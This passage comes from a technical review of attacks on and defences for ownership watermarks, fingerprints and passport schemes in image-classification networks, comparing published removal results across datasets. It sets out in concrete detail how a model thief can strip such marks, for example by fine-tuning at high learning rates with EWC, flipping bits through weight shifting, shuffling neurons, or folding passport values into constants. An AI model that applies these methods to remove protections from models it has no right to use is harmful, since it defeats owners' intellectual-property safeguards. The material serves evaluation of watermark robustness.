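Another problem, which Liu and Chang (2026) point out in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, is that EWC assigns little importance to the weights that produce confident, correct predictions. The gradient at the classifier head is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is close to zero for these predictions. Other things being equal, the formula above gives the correct class's weights about 25 times less importance for an image classified correctly with probability 0.99 than for one at 0.5. If the program uses only the true label, as many programs do, the ratio is 2,500.

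This could matter for REFIT, because in most of the experiments the attacker's images came from the owner's training set, which the marked model had already learned. The rescaling corrects the overall size of the estimates but not the excessive influence of the few images the model was unsure about. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the class scores before computing F, and report much less forgetting in ordinary continual learning. They did not try their version on watermarks, so the results below may understate how much EWC can help an attacker.

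### Unlabelled images

The attacker can also download pictures and use the stolen model to label them. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled pictures from STL-10 or images from ImageNet32, and added up to 50 of them to each training batch. Many showed things outside the model's classes, so the labels often didn't describe what was pictured. But the labels still reflected how the marked model responds to a wide range of inputs, so training on them kept the new model's behaviour close to the old one's.

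The watermark mostly does not transfer because it consists of responses to secret images that are not in the download. But copying the marked model's behaviour more closely can transfer some of it. When Chen and colleagues trained on the model's raw scores for every class instead of only its top choice, the resulting model tended to match more trigger labels.

### How much accuracy the attacker keeps

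Chen and colleagues tested four types of watermark. For the pattern type, the owner prints the word "TEST" across ordinary pictures and assigns them all to one class. Exponential weighting uses unaltered training images with wrong labels and shrinks small weights during embedding so that the mark depends on large ones. The other two types are the trigger set of abstract images with random labels and adversarial frontier stitching. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for an attacker with 20% of the training set. Every fine-tuned model in it has a watermark accuracy below the owner's threshold, which is 58% for frontier stitching and 10% for the others.

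| Watermark | Marked model | New model from scratch | High rate alone | High rate with EWC | High rate with STL-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "TEST" pattern | 73.8% | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Abstract images | 73.4% | 56.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Exponential weighting | 75.0% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| Frontier stitching | 73.1% | 56.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 71.7% |

Even the simplest attack, fine-tuning at a high learning rate alone, leaves a model roughly 12 to 14 points more accurate than one the attacker could train from the same labelled data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) recovers 0.3 to 2.9 points of the lost accuracy, and using unlabelled images recovers more. Average accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. For exponential weighting, accuracy on the five worst classes was 34% to 43% after fine-tuning at a high rate alone, 32% to 49% with EWC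 and 46% to 56% with unlabelled images.

The results depend heavily on the attacker's share of the data. The next table covers abstract images on CIFAR-100, where the marked model scored 73.4%. It includes a tougher comparison with a new model trained from random weights on the attacker's labelled data plus STL-10 pictures labelled by the stolen model.

| Share of labelled data | From scratch | From scratch with STL-10 images | High rate alone | High rate with EWC | High rate with STL-10 images |
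|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2% | – | – | 66.0% |
| 20% | 56.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

The new model in the third column never had a watermark, and it needs only the stolen model's answers, not its weights. It comes within four points of the best fine-tuned model with 20% of the data, and within 1.4 points with 80%. Much of the attacker's gain on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from the answers. The weights matter more on a harder task, the first 500 classes of ImageNet32. With 20% of the data, the new model reached 48.3% accuracy there, while fine-tuning at a high rate with both EWC and unlabelled images reached 57.0%. The marked model reached 60.0%.

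Chen and colleagues concluded from ImageNet32 that pattern watermarks may be the easiest to remove, because attacks on them left the most accurate models. But the pattern model was also the most accurate before the attacks. With 20% of the data and both techniques, removing the pattern watermark lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 1.4 for exponential weighting and about three for each of the other two watermarks.

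They also compared their attack with fine-pruning. Pruning alone cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.5% to 53.3% and still left 71% of the trigger labels intact. Pruning made little difference once they fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. When they used 20% of the CIFAR-100 data, the model reached 67.3% accuracy with pruning and 67.8% without.

### New tasks and new heads

Adi and colleagues had found that 72% of the trigger labels remained after they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on STL-10. Chen and colleagues repeated this transfer at higher learning rates, and all four watermarks fell below the threshold when they again restored the original head to check for them. The attacker had 5,000 labelled STL-10 pictures. A new model trained on these reached 66.2% accuracy, while the watermarked CIFAR-10 model fine-tuned at a high learning rate reached between 82.8% and 84.0%, about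 the same as when it was fine-tuned with no attempt to remove the watermark.

Models pretrained on ImageNet32 were more accurate, but removing their watermarks lowered accuracy more. These models reached 92% to 93% on STL-10 when fine-tuned without regard to the watermark. The high learning rate alone reduced the pattern-marked model's accuracy to 88.9%. EWC raised that to 91.1%, and adding unlabelled STL-10 pictures raised it to 93.3%, which recovered all the lost accuracy.

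EWC needs an extra step because the original weights were trained for a different task. The attacker first fine-tunes at a low learning rate, which produces a good STL-10 model that usually still carries the watermark. The attacker uses this model's weights as the old weights θ* and uses the model to label the unlabelled pictures, then fine-tunes again at a high learning rate.

An attacker who moves to a new list of classes must reset the head. When the task stayed the same, Chen and colleagues tried both full fine-tuning and a head reset with full retraining, and found that the reset gave no further benefit. This makes sense if the watermark is mostly in the extractor, as its survival under head-only retraining had suggested. The existing head already suits the attacker's task, and replacing it does not change the features the extractor computes for trigger images.

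### Choosing a learning rate without seeing the watermark

*Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) objected that REFIT requires knowledge of the watermark type to tune its settings. The objection has some merit. The best starting learning rates ranged from 0.003 to 0.15, and Chen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy after removal. A thief without the trigger set cannot check whether removal has succeeded. Chen and colleagues had already said that 0.05 worked relatively well in every case and that a cautious attacker can assume a strong watermark. Such an attacker would probably get somewhat lower accuracy than the tables show.

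Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, compared REFIT with their own attack, WILD. WILD covers random rectangles of each training picture with noise, on the theory that many triggers work by covering part of a picture. It then trains the model to compute similar features for the covered and uncovered versions. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training data. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the share of trigger images that still received the owner's label.

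| Attack | Noise added to pictures | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6%, 100% | 91.7%, 100% |
| REFIT at 0.001 | 90.4%, 82.7% | 89.9%, 100% |
| REFIT at 0.003 | 89.2%, 8.9% | 88.7%, 35% |
| REFIT at 0.005 | 87.8%, 1.9% | 87.5%, 22% |
| WILD | 90.1%, 0.8% | 89.1%, 14% |

The training algorithm here was RMSProp, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so these learning rates are not directly comparable with those above. Again, higher rates weaken the watermark but also reduce accuracy. WILD gives a better trade-off on CIFAR-10.

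Liu, Li and colleagues also wrote that REFIT cannot effectively remove marks made from noise or unrelated images, but their evidence for MNIST is weak. At the highest learning rate tested, 58% of the unrelated images still matched, but test accuracy was 98.7%, slightly above the marked model's 98.5%. An attacker who had lost no accuracy would have raised the rate further. The 2018 tests had the same flaw, which here affects a comparison between two attacks.

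### Attacks that go beyond fine-tuning

Aiken and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes remove a watermark with very little data. For each class, their laundering attack searches for the smallest change to a picture that pushes the model towards that class. This change is a rough reconstruction of a possible trigger. The attack compares each neuron's average activation on pictures with and without the reconstruction, and zeroes the incoming weights of neurons that respond much more strongly to it. It then retrains the model on the reconstructed triggers with corrected labels. If the original triggers are unrelated images, they have no correct label, so the attack assigns their reconstructions to the class that seems least likely to carry the watermark.

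On CIFAR-10, about 36 pictures per class were enough to reduce a watermark made of printed text from 100% to 1.4%, while test accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.7%. In the paper that introduced this watermark, pruning 90% of the network left 99.5% of the mark and lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 64.9%. The two tests used models of different quality, but that does not explain such a large contrast. The mark's survival under crude pruning that ruined the model was weak evidence that it would survive a targeted attack.

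The trigger set of abstract images was harder to remove. With 10.8% of the training data, Aiken and colleagues reduced accuracy on it to 7%, below the 12% they measured in an unmarked model. Test accuracy fell by 3.3 points when the owner had added the mark to a finished model, and by 7.1 points when the mark had been there from the start of training. The larger loss would not count as removal under the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues later set. Early marks were therefore still harder to remove with this much stronger attack, but only in the sense that removing them lowered test accuracy more.

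Adi and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that an attacker with limited access to correct labels could not remove the watermark, even with unlimited computing time. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed it with no correct labels, using public data and the marked model's own answers. Their basic attack takes about as long as training a model from scratch, so it does not refute the separate claim about attackers with limited time. They also describe a faster version for an attacker who has the model's weights.

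Guo and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on such answers was much less effective. After ten passes, about 70% of the abstract images still matched on CIFAR-10 and at least 75% on CIFAR-100. They give a single starting learning rate, 0.2, but do not say whether it applies to the fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how strong this test was.

Guo and colleagues' own attack mainly changes the pictures given to the model. The attacker enlarges each picture, replaces some rows and columns of pixels with local medians, shifts and warps it slightly, and shrinks it again. A short round of fine-tuning on unlabelled pictures treated the same way helps the model classify the distorted pictures. Ordinary photographs remain recognisable, but the model has memorised the exact trigger images and often fails on distorted versions of them. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 pictures used for fine-tuning, matches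 on the abstract trigger images fell from 100% to 8% and test accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. The match rate is the lowest of five runs, which favours the attack, though Guo and colleagues say the averages lead to the same conclusion.

This defeats an owner who can only send queries to the thief's server. It is weaker evidence that the weights no longer contain the watermark, because an owner who obtained the model could test it on undistorted images. Guo and colleagues do not report what such a test would show. They also found that when the owner trained the watermark on distorted copies of the trigger images as well as the originals, at least 94% of the labels survived the distortion. They left open whether an attacker who knew about this defence could get around it.

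## 2021 to 2026: watermarks and fingerprints are tested side by side

By 2021, researchers had tested each watermark with different attacks, models and settings, so nobody could say which was hardest to remove. Lukas and colleagues put eleven of them through the same tests, and all eleven failed. Designers then built new watermarks to withstand the attacks that had worked, but as with earlier watermarks, it is unclear how hard the attackers in these tests tried to remove them.

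### Eleven watermarks and one set of attacks

Seven of the eleven schemes teach the model particular answers to secret trigger images, and three embed bits in the weights or activations. The eleventh, DAWN, changes a few of the answers a server sends its customers, so it does not protect against a thief who already has the weights. One of the seven, the entangled watermark, adds a training penalty that pulls the features of the trigger images towards those of ordinary images. Making the model forget the triggers should therefore damage its ordinary performance too.

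The attacks either altered the stolen model's weights, distorted its input pictures, or trained a different model to imitate it. Attackers who altered the weights had a third of the training pictures, while those who trained an imitation had all of them, but without labels.

Lukas and colleagues treated each contest between owner and attacker as a game, so that a scheme would not be blamed for a badly chosen setting. The owner picks the setting that leaves the attacker worst off, and the attacker picks the best reply. An attack scores zero if it fails and the test accuracy of the resulting model if it succeeds. A scheme counts as robust only if at least one of its settings defeats every attack. This is fair to the owner but generous to the attacker, who chooses an attack already knowing the results, which a real thief would not know.

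On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the drop was three points for the entangled watermark and at most two for the others. Even before any attack, the entangled watermark and one made from a small patch sometimes caused the model to stop recognizing an entire class. This lowers average accuracy on ImageNet by only about 0.1 points, so it is easy to miss.

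The most effective single attack was transfer learning. The attacker downloads a public model trained on other pictures, gives it a new head, and trains it for about five passes on pictures labeled by the stolen model. On ImageNet this took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. Lukas and colleagues write that it removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, although their results list DAWN as an exception. On ImageNet two watermarks survived until the attacker also mixed the labels with a uniform distribution over all classes.

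A model made this way contains none of the stolen weights, so this attack's success does little to show whether a thief can remove a mark from the weights themselves. But attacks that altered the weights did nearly as well, removing every mark on CIFAR-10 and every mark except the entangled one on ImageNet.

### Attacks on the way the owner reads the mark

Two of the successful attacks exploited the owner's reading procedure. The bits of Uchida and colleagues come from weighted sums over a layer's average filter. An attack called weight shifting subtracts a multiple of that average from every filter in the layer:

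new filter = old filter − λ × average filter

The average of the new filters is (1 − λ) times the old average. On ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues set λ to 1.3, which makes the new average −0.3 times the old one. Every sum changes sign, so every bit flips. The model loses accuracy, which the attacker recovers with five passes of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, they set λ to 1.5, added random noise and fine-tuned for ten passes.

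They count this as removal because the bits no longer match. But a mark with every bit inverted is as unlikely to arise by chance as an intact one, so an owner could reasonably test for both. An attacker who expected that could set λ to 1, which makes the average zero, so neither version of the mark can be read.

The other attack needs no training. It shuffles the neurons within a layer, which Uchida and colleagues had guarded against by averaging over the filters. Rouhani and colleagues read their watermark bits from activations in a fixed order, so the shuffling scrambled the bits without reducing the network's accuracy.

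### How the older attacks compared

Lukas and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, both kinds of head reset, pruning and overwriting, but their paper does not rank them. Weight shifting was the only change to the weights that removed Uchida and colleagues' watermark on either dataset, so all of the older attacks failed against that watermark at the settings tested.

The overwriting result seems to contradict the 2018 one, in which a second mark destroyed the first. That attack succeeded only when the second mark had nearly as many bits as the layer had weights, or more. Lukas and colleagues set their thresholds with 100-bit marks, and their CIFAR-10 layer had 432 weights, so a second mark of 100 bits would have disturbed the first much less.

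The failure of fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the description of the attack gives no learning rate. A related attack, which uses a penalty to strongly shrink the weights for a few passes and then fine-tunes to recover accuracy, did work on trigger sets. It removed the abstract-image watermark of Adi and colleagues on both datasets, and several other watermarks on CIFAR-10 only. Moving the weights far from their starting values evidently matters more than the number of passes, as the experiments with higher learning rates had already suggested.

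They found that watermarks were generally harder to remove on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and suggest that attacks on ImageNet models do more damage to the model. A designer who tests only on CIFAR-10 may therefore underestimate how hard a watermark is to remove as easily as overestimate it.

### Repairing the mark in nearby models

Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, measured how far an attacker has to move a network's weights to remove a watermark, as a percentage of the magnitude of the full weight vector. Forty steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.05 moved the weights by 14% and largely erased an ordinary trigger-set watermark. A 3% move was enough in the direction that weakens the watermark fastest. Many accurate models without the watermark therefore lie close to the watermarked one.

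Their defence finds such models during training and restores the mark in them. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the error on ordinary photographs.
2. Compute the gradient of the error on the trigger images, and move the weights a short distance in the direction that increases this error. On CIFAR-10 the distance is 2% of the weights' total size.
3. At this displaced point, where the mark is weak, compute the gradient that would restore the trigger labels.
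4. Go back to the original weights and update them with both the photograph gradient and a scaled-down version of the restoring gradient.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, training minimises

error on photographs(θ) + α × max error on triggers(θ + δ)

where δ can be any change up to the size limit. The search in the second step only approximates the maximum.

The method did not work at first because the networks rescale the values in each layer using the average and spread of the current batch, and trigger images have different averages from photographs. The owner was strengthening the mark under conditions that an attacker, who trains on photographs, would never reproduce. Gan and colleagues then rescaled the trigger images using the statistics of a batch of photographs. With this correction, the mark lost an average of 10 percentage points across six attacks, compared with 63 without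 it and 59 for an ordinary watermark.

The fine-tuning attacker had 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data and made 30 passes through it. The learning rate started at 0.05, half the owner's starting rate, and halved every five passes.

| Trigger images | Ordinary watermark left | Repaired watermark left | Accuracy of the repaired model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with "TEST" printed on them | 56.8% | 96.6% | 93.4%, 91.7% |
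| Photographs with added noise | 28.4% | 66.5% | 93.5%, 91.6% |
| Unrelated pictures of house numbers | 18.8% | 96.2% | 93.3%, 91.5% |

This test is much harder than those of 2018, and the improvement is large, but harder tests were available. The ordinary "TEST" watermark kept 57% of its labels, well above the 20% threshold that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it kept 20%, whereas Chen and colleagues had brought a similar mark below 10% with the same share of the data and almost the same final accuracy. The strength of an attack depends on more than its starting learning rate. Chen and colleagues tuned their settings for each mark and lowered the rate slowly, while Gan and colleagues' attacker spent the last five passes at about 0.0016.

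The defence also has weaknesses. Aiken and colleagues' laundering attack, which reconstructs likely triggers, cut the repaired noise watermark to 3% on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by less than three points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning left 58% of the "TEST" mark and 34% of the noise mark, though 94% of the unrelated pictures still received the owner's label. Before any attack, the repaired "TEST" model was about 2.5 points less accurate on this subset than a model with an ordinary watermark.

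Gan and colleagues concede that limiting how much the weights can change is a simplification. A real attacker can change them by any amount, as long as the model stays accurate.

They also compared several protections at different learning rates. The table gives the share of each protection that remained. For non-transferable learning (NTL) used as a watermark, that share is the model's error rate on patched images. The fingerprint is a set of slightly altered images on which a model and its copies make the same mistakes.

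| Protection | Before | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE, another trigger-set watermark | 97.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 10.0% |
| NTL as a watermark | 87.5% | 89.5% | 46.4% | 36.7% |
| Fingerprint from altered images | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Repaired "TEST" watermark | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, three of the four protections appeared almost unaffected. At 0.02, two of those three were weaker, and one had lost more than half its strength. The original NTL and fingerprint papers reported results at 0.001 but not at the higher rates.

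### How long trigger sets last

In 2025, Ngo and colleagues independently tested Gan and colleagues' method and four other trigger-set schemes: Adi and colleagues' original scheme, the entangled watermark, a scheme that adds random noise to the weights while embedding the mark, and one that trains different layers in turn to spread the mark through the network. They fine-tuned for 50 passes on 30% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which the owner had not used.

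All five watermarks faded, and none consistently lasted longest. On ResNet-18, the differences were small. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the repaired watermark lasted longest, particularly at the lowest learning rate. Trigger sets whose images all had the same label usually outlasted those with several labels.

The learning rates, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001, were less gentle than they look. Ngo and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its steps much as RMSProp does, and the owner's training with Adam had also started at 0.001. Their strongest attack therefore used the owner's full starting rate and kept it constant.

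This may explain why the repaired watermark did worse here on ResNet-18 than in its inventors' tests, although the trigger sets also differed. Ngo and colleagues used 200 trigger images, about half as many as Gan and colleagues did. Their graphs of the attack show that the marks fade, but they leave out test accuracy, so they don't show how much of it the attacker loses.

They also trained imitations of the marked models on the owner's training pictures, using labels from the marked model. The entangled watermark was designed to survive this attack, and with ResNet-18 it kept between 65% and 69% of its labels for three of the four kinds of trigger image. The other schemes kept at most 46%. For the fourth kind, pictures with text printed on them, no scheme kept more than 9%. Retraining on the owner's original data had restored marks after fine-tuning, but it did not restore them in imitations,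 because an imitation starts from different weights and has no earlier low point in the loss nearby to return to.

### Hiding where the mark is

Attackers can also overwrite a mark, and *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* tries to prevent this by hiding which weights carry it. The scheme, NeuralMark, starts with a secret table of random numbers. A hash function converts the table into a 256-bit watermark that nobody can convert back. The owner lines up these bits with the weights of a layer, repeating the bits as needed, and keeps only the weights that fall beside a 1. They repeat this filtering four times, average the remaining weights in groups, and embed the bits in the averages much as Uchida and colleagues did.

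Each round keeps about half the remaining weights, so four rounds keep about one in sixteen. An attacker who embeds a second mark has a different hash and therefore selects a different set of weights. If the two selections are independent, the attacker's set includes only about a sixteenth of the owner's weights.

The hash also stops forgery. With the older scheme, an attacker can invent a watermark and solve for a secret table that reads it out of the model's existing weights. This attack worked every time against Uchida and colleagues' watermark. Under NeuralMark, changing the table changes the watermark unpredictably, and forged watermarks matched about 49% of the bits, no better than random guessing.

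The overwriting tests ran for 100 passes on the layer that held the mark. Even when the attacker's embedding penalty was 1,000 times as strong as the owner's, all of NeuralMark's bits survived. When the model was moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, only 54% of the older mark's bits remained, close to the 50% expected by chance. Raising the learning rate did more damage. When the model was moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 at a rate of 0.01, 96.5% of NeuralMark's bits remained and accuracy was 69.1%. A rate of 0.1 left only 60.5% of the bits but also cut accuracy to 51.9%.

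*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* reports no results for learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1, where an attacker would look for a rate that removes the watermark without damaging the model. Chen and colleagues had used a rate of about 0.05 and lowered it during training.

The paper requires 226 of the 256 bits (88.28%) to match. This threshold is sensible against forgers, who can try many keys, but it is a strict test of whether a mark has survived. An unmarked model would match 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A rival mark that falls to 73% still matches about 187 bits, more than seven standard deviations above chance. The paper counts that mark as lost, but an owner who had registered the key in advance would have overwhelming evidence.

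### Do the new fine-tuning tests repeat the old ones?

The networks and training recipes differ, so a learning rate means more when set beside the rate at which the owner began training.

| Test | Owner's starting rate | Attacker's starting rate | Attacker's rate as a share of the owner's | Passes | Attacker's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues, 2018 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% | 20 | As much as the owner's |
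| Gan and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% | 30 | 20% of the training set |
| Ngo and colleagues | 0.001 (Adam) | 0.0001 to 0.001 (Adam) | 10% to 100% | 50 | 30% of the training set |
| *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, main test | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10% | 100 | A different dataset |
| *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, extra test | 0.01 | 0.005 and 0.01 | 50% and 100% | 100 | CIFAR-10, for a CIFAR-100 model |

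NeuralMark's main test is somewhat stronger than the 2018 tests. The attacker resets the head and retrains every layer for 100 passes at ten times the owner's final learning rate. NeuralMark kept all its bits in every case, the 2017 scheme of Uchida and colleagues kept at least 92%, and two newer schemes kept at least 96%. All of them passed the paper's own threshold, so the test was still too weak to separate good watermarks from poor ones.

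The extra test is better evidence. It used a learning rate of 0.01, the owner's full starting rate, and 96.9% of NeuralMark's bits still matched. Accuracy on the new task was 91.3%, compared with 93.7% at the lower rate. Without the averaging step, only 81.6% of the bits matched, which is below the threshold. NeuralMark has therefore survived one serious fine-tuning attack, on one network and one pair of datasets, from an attacker who did nothing to preserve accuracy. None of these experiments combined a high rate with elastic weight consolidation or unlabelled pictures, the methods that let Chen and colleagues train harder without ruining the model.

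### When pruning destroys the model first

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* also reports a test in which an attacker sets a randomly chosen share of the weights in the marked layer to zero. The model is a ResNet-18 that scored 76.3% on CIFAR-100 before pruning.

| Share of the layer set to zero | NeuralMark bits matched | Test accuracy | Bits matched without averaging | Test accuracy without averaging |
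|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 69.9% | 90.6% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 99.2% | 43.9% | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 9.9% | 69.9% | 16.1% |

At 40% pruning, the model has lost more than the five points of accuracy that Lukas and colleagues allow. At 80%, it is nearly useless, but the watermark is almost intact. Even without averaging, the watermark fails only after the model has lost much of its value. Random pruning is therefore no threat, but it is a crude attack, and the paper does not follow it with fine-tuning to recover the lost accuracy.

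Gan and colleagues used the more selective method of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They removed the 90% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded least to ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned at a starting learning rate of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, their "TEST" watermark kept 98% of its labels. On the ImageNet subset, it kept only 21% while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 68.4%, so the method removed most of the watermark there and left the model useful.

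Another attack in the same experiments prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. On the ImageNet subset, 99% of the repaired "TEST" mark survived this pruning, but the model's accuracy fell to 56.2%. The high survival rate is not evidence of robustness, since no thief would want a model that inaccurate.

### Tying accuracy to a passport

Passport schemes make the model depend on a secret input, so that an attacker who discards the secret loses accuracy. They use the normalisation layers, which rescale the values x computed by the layer before:

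output = γ × (x − average) / spread + β

In an ordinary network, γ and β are numbers learned in training. Xu, Cui and Chang (2025) describe in *CHIP* how the first passport scheme instead computes them by passing a secret pattern, the passport, through the layer's own filters. With the wrong passport, γ and β are wrong, so the model performs badly. The owner also trains the signs of the γ values to encode a signature.

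In early passport schemes, an attacker who obtained a genuine passport could search for a very different one that gave the same signature and nearly the same accuracy, and then claim to be the owner. Later schemes derived the signature from a hash of the passport, which blocks this search but ties the model to a single passport. CHIP uses a chameleon hash, for which only the holder of a secret key can find different inputs that give the same output. The owner can therefore give each customer a different passport and certificate that lead to the same signature, and can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

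Xu and colleagues report that CHIP resists both forgery and removal. The threat they consider includes a customer with a genuine passport, and the control over use looks weak against that customer. γ and β are constants for a fixed passport and fixed filters, so the customer can compute them once, store them as ordinary numbers and pass on a model that needs no passport. This follows from the equations of the first scheme, and it should apply to CHIP too if its γ and β also depend only on the weights and the passport. The signs of γ would still contain the signature, so the owner could prove ownership but could no longer prevent use.

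Whether the signature then survives fine-tuning depends on how far the γ values move. Earlier passport schemes push them only about 0.1 past zero, on the assumption that small values receive small gradients and rarely change sign. That assumption is safest at low learning rates, because larger steps can quickly cross such a narrow margin.

### Fingerprints and models turned to another task

A fingerprint identifies a model by traits it already has. The owner searches for inputs that the model and its copies answer in an unusual way. Because the owner adds nothing to the model, accuracy does not suffer, and there is no separate hidden task for the model to forget. The unusual answers can still change when the weights change, as the fall from 100% to 81% in Gan and colleagues' comparison showed.

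Most fingerprints also require the suspect model to give the same kind of answer as the original. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who keeps an image classifier's feature extractor, attaches a head that outlines objects or draws boxes around them, and fine-tunes the result. The new model no longer returns class labels, so the owner cannot compare its answers with the original's. Geng and colleagues call this a new attack, though Adi and colleagues had already tested replacing the head. Those tests covered only other classification tasks, and the owner could put the old head back. In *UniReFP*, the owner can only send queries.

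Their method creates groups of slightly altered pictures. Within a group, the alterations make the protected model detect the same object classes in every picture and compute similar features for each one. The owner also trains the alterations on unrelated models, so that those models respond as differently as possible to the pictures in a group. To check a suspect model, the owner lists the classes it finds in each picture, whether it outputs labels, boxes or outlines, and measures how well the lists agree within each group, where high agreement suggests that the suspect is a copy.

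Geng and colleagues report that this method works better than earlier fingerprints after a change of task, ordinary fine-tuning, pruning, or combinations of these. It relies on the new task's output still revealing what kinds of object are in a picture, and on the extractor changing little while the thief trains the new head. The attack they describe involves only light fine-tuning. A thief with enough data for the new task could train the extractor at a much higher learning rate, as Chen and colleagues did when they moved watermarked models to STL-10 and removed the marks with little or no loss of accuracy.

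## 2021 to 2024: a barrier in the features survives six attacks and falls to a seventh

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner prove a theft, but they do not stop the thief from using the model. Non-transferable learning (NTL) can do both, because the model's failure on the target domain can serve as a barrier against unauthorised use or as proof of ownership. Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that the barrier survived six removal attacks, including some that had defeated earlier watermarks. In 2024 another group broke it with a tenth of the source data and no examples from the target domain.

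### How NTL trains a model to fail

NTL starts with ordinary training on the source domain. The source error, L_S, measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. L_T is the same error on the target domain. To keep accuracy on the source and destroy it on the target, training has to make L_S small and L_T large, so they first consider minimising

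L_S − min(β, α × L_T)

The factor α, set to 0.1, scales the target error, and β, set to 1, caps the scaled error. Without the cap, training could keep lowering the total by making the target predictions worse instead of reducing the source error. Suppose the source error L_S is 0.05. If the scaled target error is 0.4, the total is −0.35. If it is 1, the total is −0.95. The total stays at −0.95 even if the scaled target error rises to 3, because beyond the cap only the source error affects training.

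The final version also measures how far apart the model places the features of the two domains:

L_S − min(β, α × L_T × D), where D = min(β′, α′ × MMD)

The new factor α′ is again 0.1 and the new cap β′ is again 1. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which compares pairs of feature vectors, z and z′, by computing e^(−‖z − z′‖²). This number is 1 when the two vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The formula is

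MMD = (average over pairs of source images) − 2 × (average over pairs with one image from each domain) + (average over pairs of target images)

If the two domains have the same features, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If all the source features are at one point and all the target features are at another, a distance d away, the MMD is 2(1 − e^(−d²)), which is 1.26 when d is 1 and 1.96 when d is 2. It levels off just below 2, so pushing the domains further apart during training adds little. In practice, Wang and colleagues combine five versions of this formula with different distance scales.

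D multiplies the target error, so mistakes on the target domain barely lower the loss while the features of the two domains overlap. Training therefore pushes the model both to misclassify target images and to separate their features from those of the other domain.

### Why the barrier has to reach the features

Wang and colleagues added the distance term because the simpler loss might change only the classifier head. The head would learn to respond differently to the two domains while the extractor still gave them similar features. An attacker with a few labelled target images could then easily retrain the head and recover the lost accuracy. If the extractor itself separates the domains, its features may give a new head much less useful information about the target images.

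They also give an argument from information theory. The mutual information I(z; n) measures how much the features z reveal about the domain n that an image came from. Researchers who want a model to work in many settings try to reduce this quantity, whereas NTL tries to increase it. Wang and colleagues prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

where x is the image and y its label. The last term measures how much the features reveal about the label within a given domain. Raising the target error reduces that term and so raises the upper limit on I(z; n). A higher limit does not force I(z; n) itself to rise, which is another reason for the distance term. On MNIST, they estimated I(z; n) with separate classifiers trained to tell the domains apart, and it increased over the course of training.

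NTL worked well on images from the domains it was trained on. In a test with digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) as the source and plain MNIST digits as the target, it reduced target accuracy, compared with an ordinary model, from 97.0% to 11.7%, and source accuracy from 91.3% to 89.2%.

An owner who does not know the target domain can use a source-only version of NTL. A generator network learns to imitate the source images, then produces variants at several set distances from them. These variants serve as the target domain. The owner can also mark authorised images with a patch and train the model to fail on everything else. On digit images, accuracy on unauthorised data was then at most 42.7%, and usually below 20%.

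### Six attacks on the ownership test

To use NTL as a watermark, Wang and colleagues took ordinary images as the source domain and the same images with a faint patch as the target. The patch adds a fixed amount to the red value of every pixel in an even row or an even column, which covers three-quarters of the picture. The amount is 20 out of 255 for simple digits and 80 for CIFAR-10. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 89.2% of plain images and 81.7% of patched ones. The NTL model scored 88.9% and 14.8%, and the owner would cite that gap as proof of ownership.

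The owner trained on 8,000 images from each domain, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each attacker who fine-tuned had 30% of the training set, or about 2,400 source images, and made 200 passes through them. The attack with unlabelled data added an equal number of images from similar domains, labelled by the stolen model. For overwriting, the attacker put a small white square in the corner of one image in fifteen and trained in a second watermark. The pruning attack removed 70% of the weights, layer by layer.

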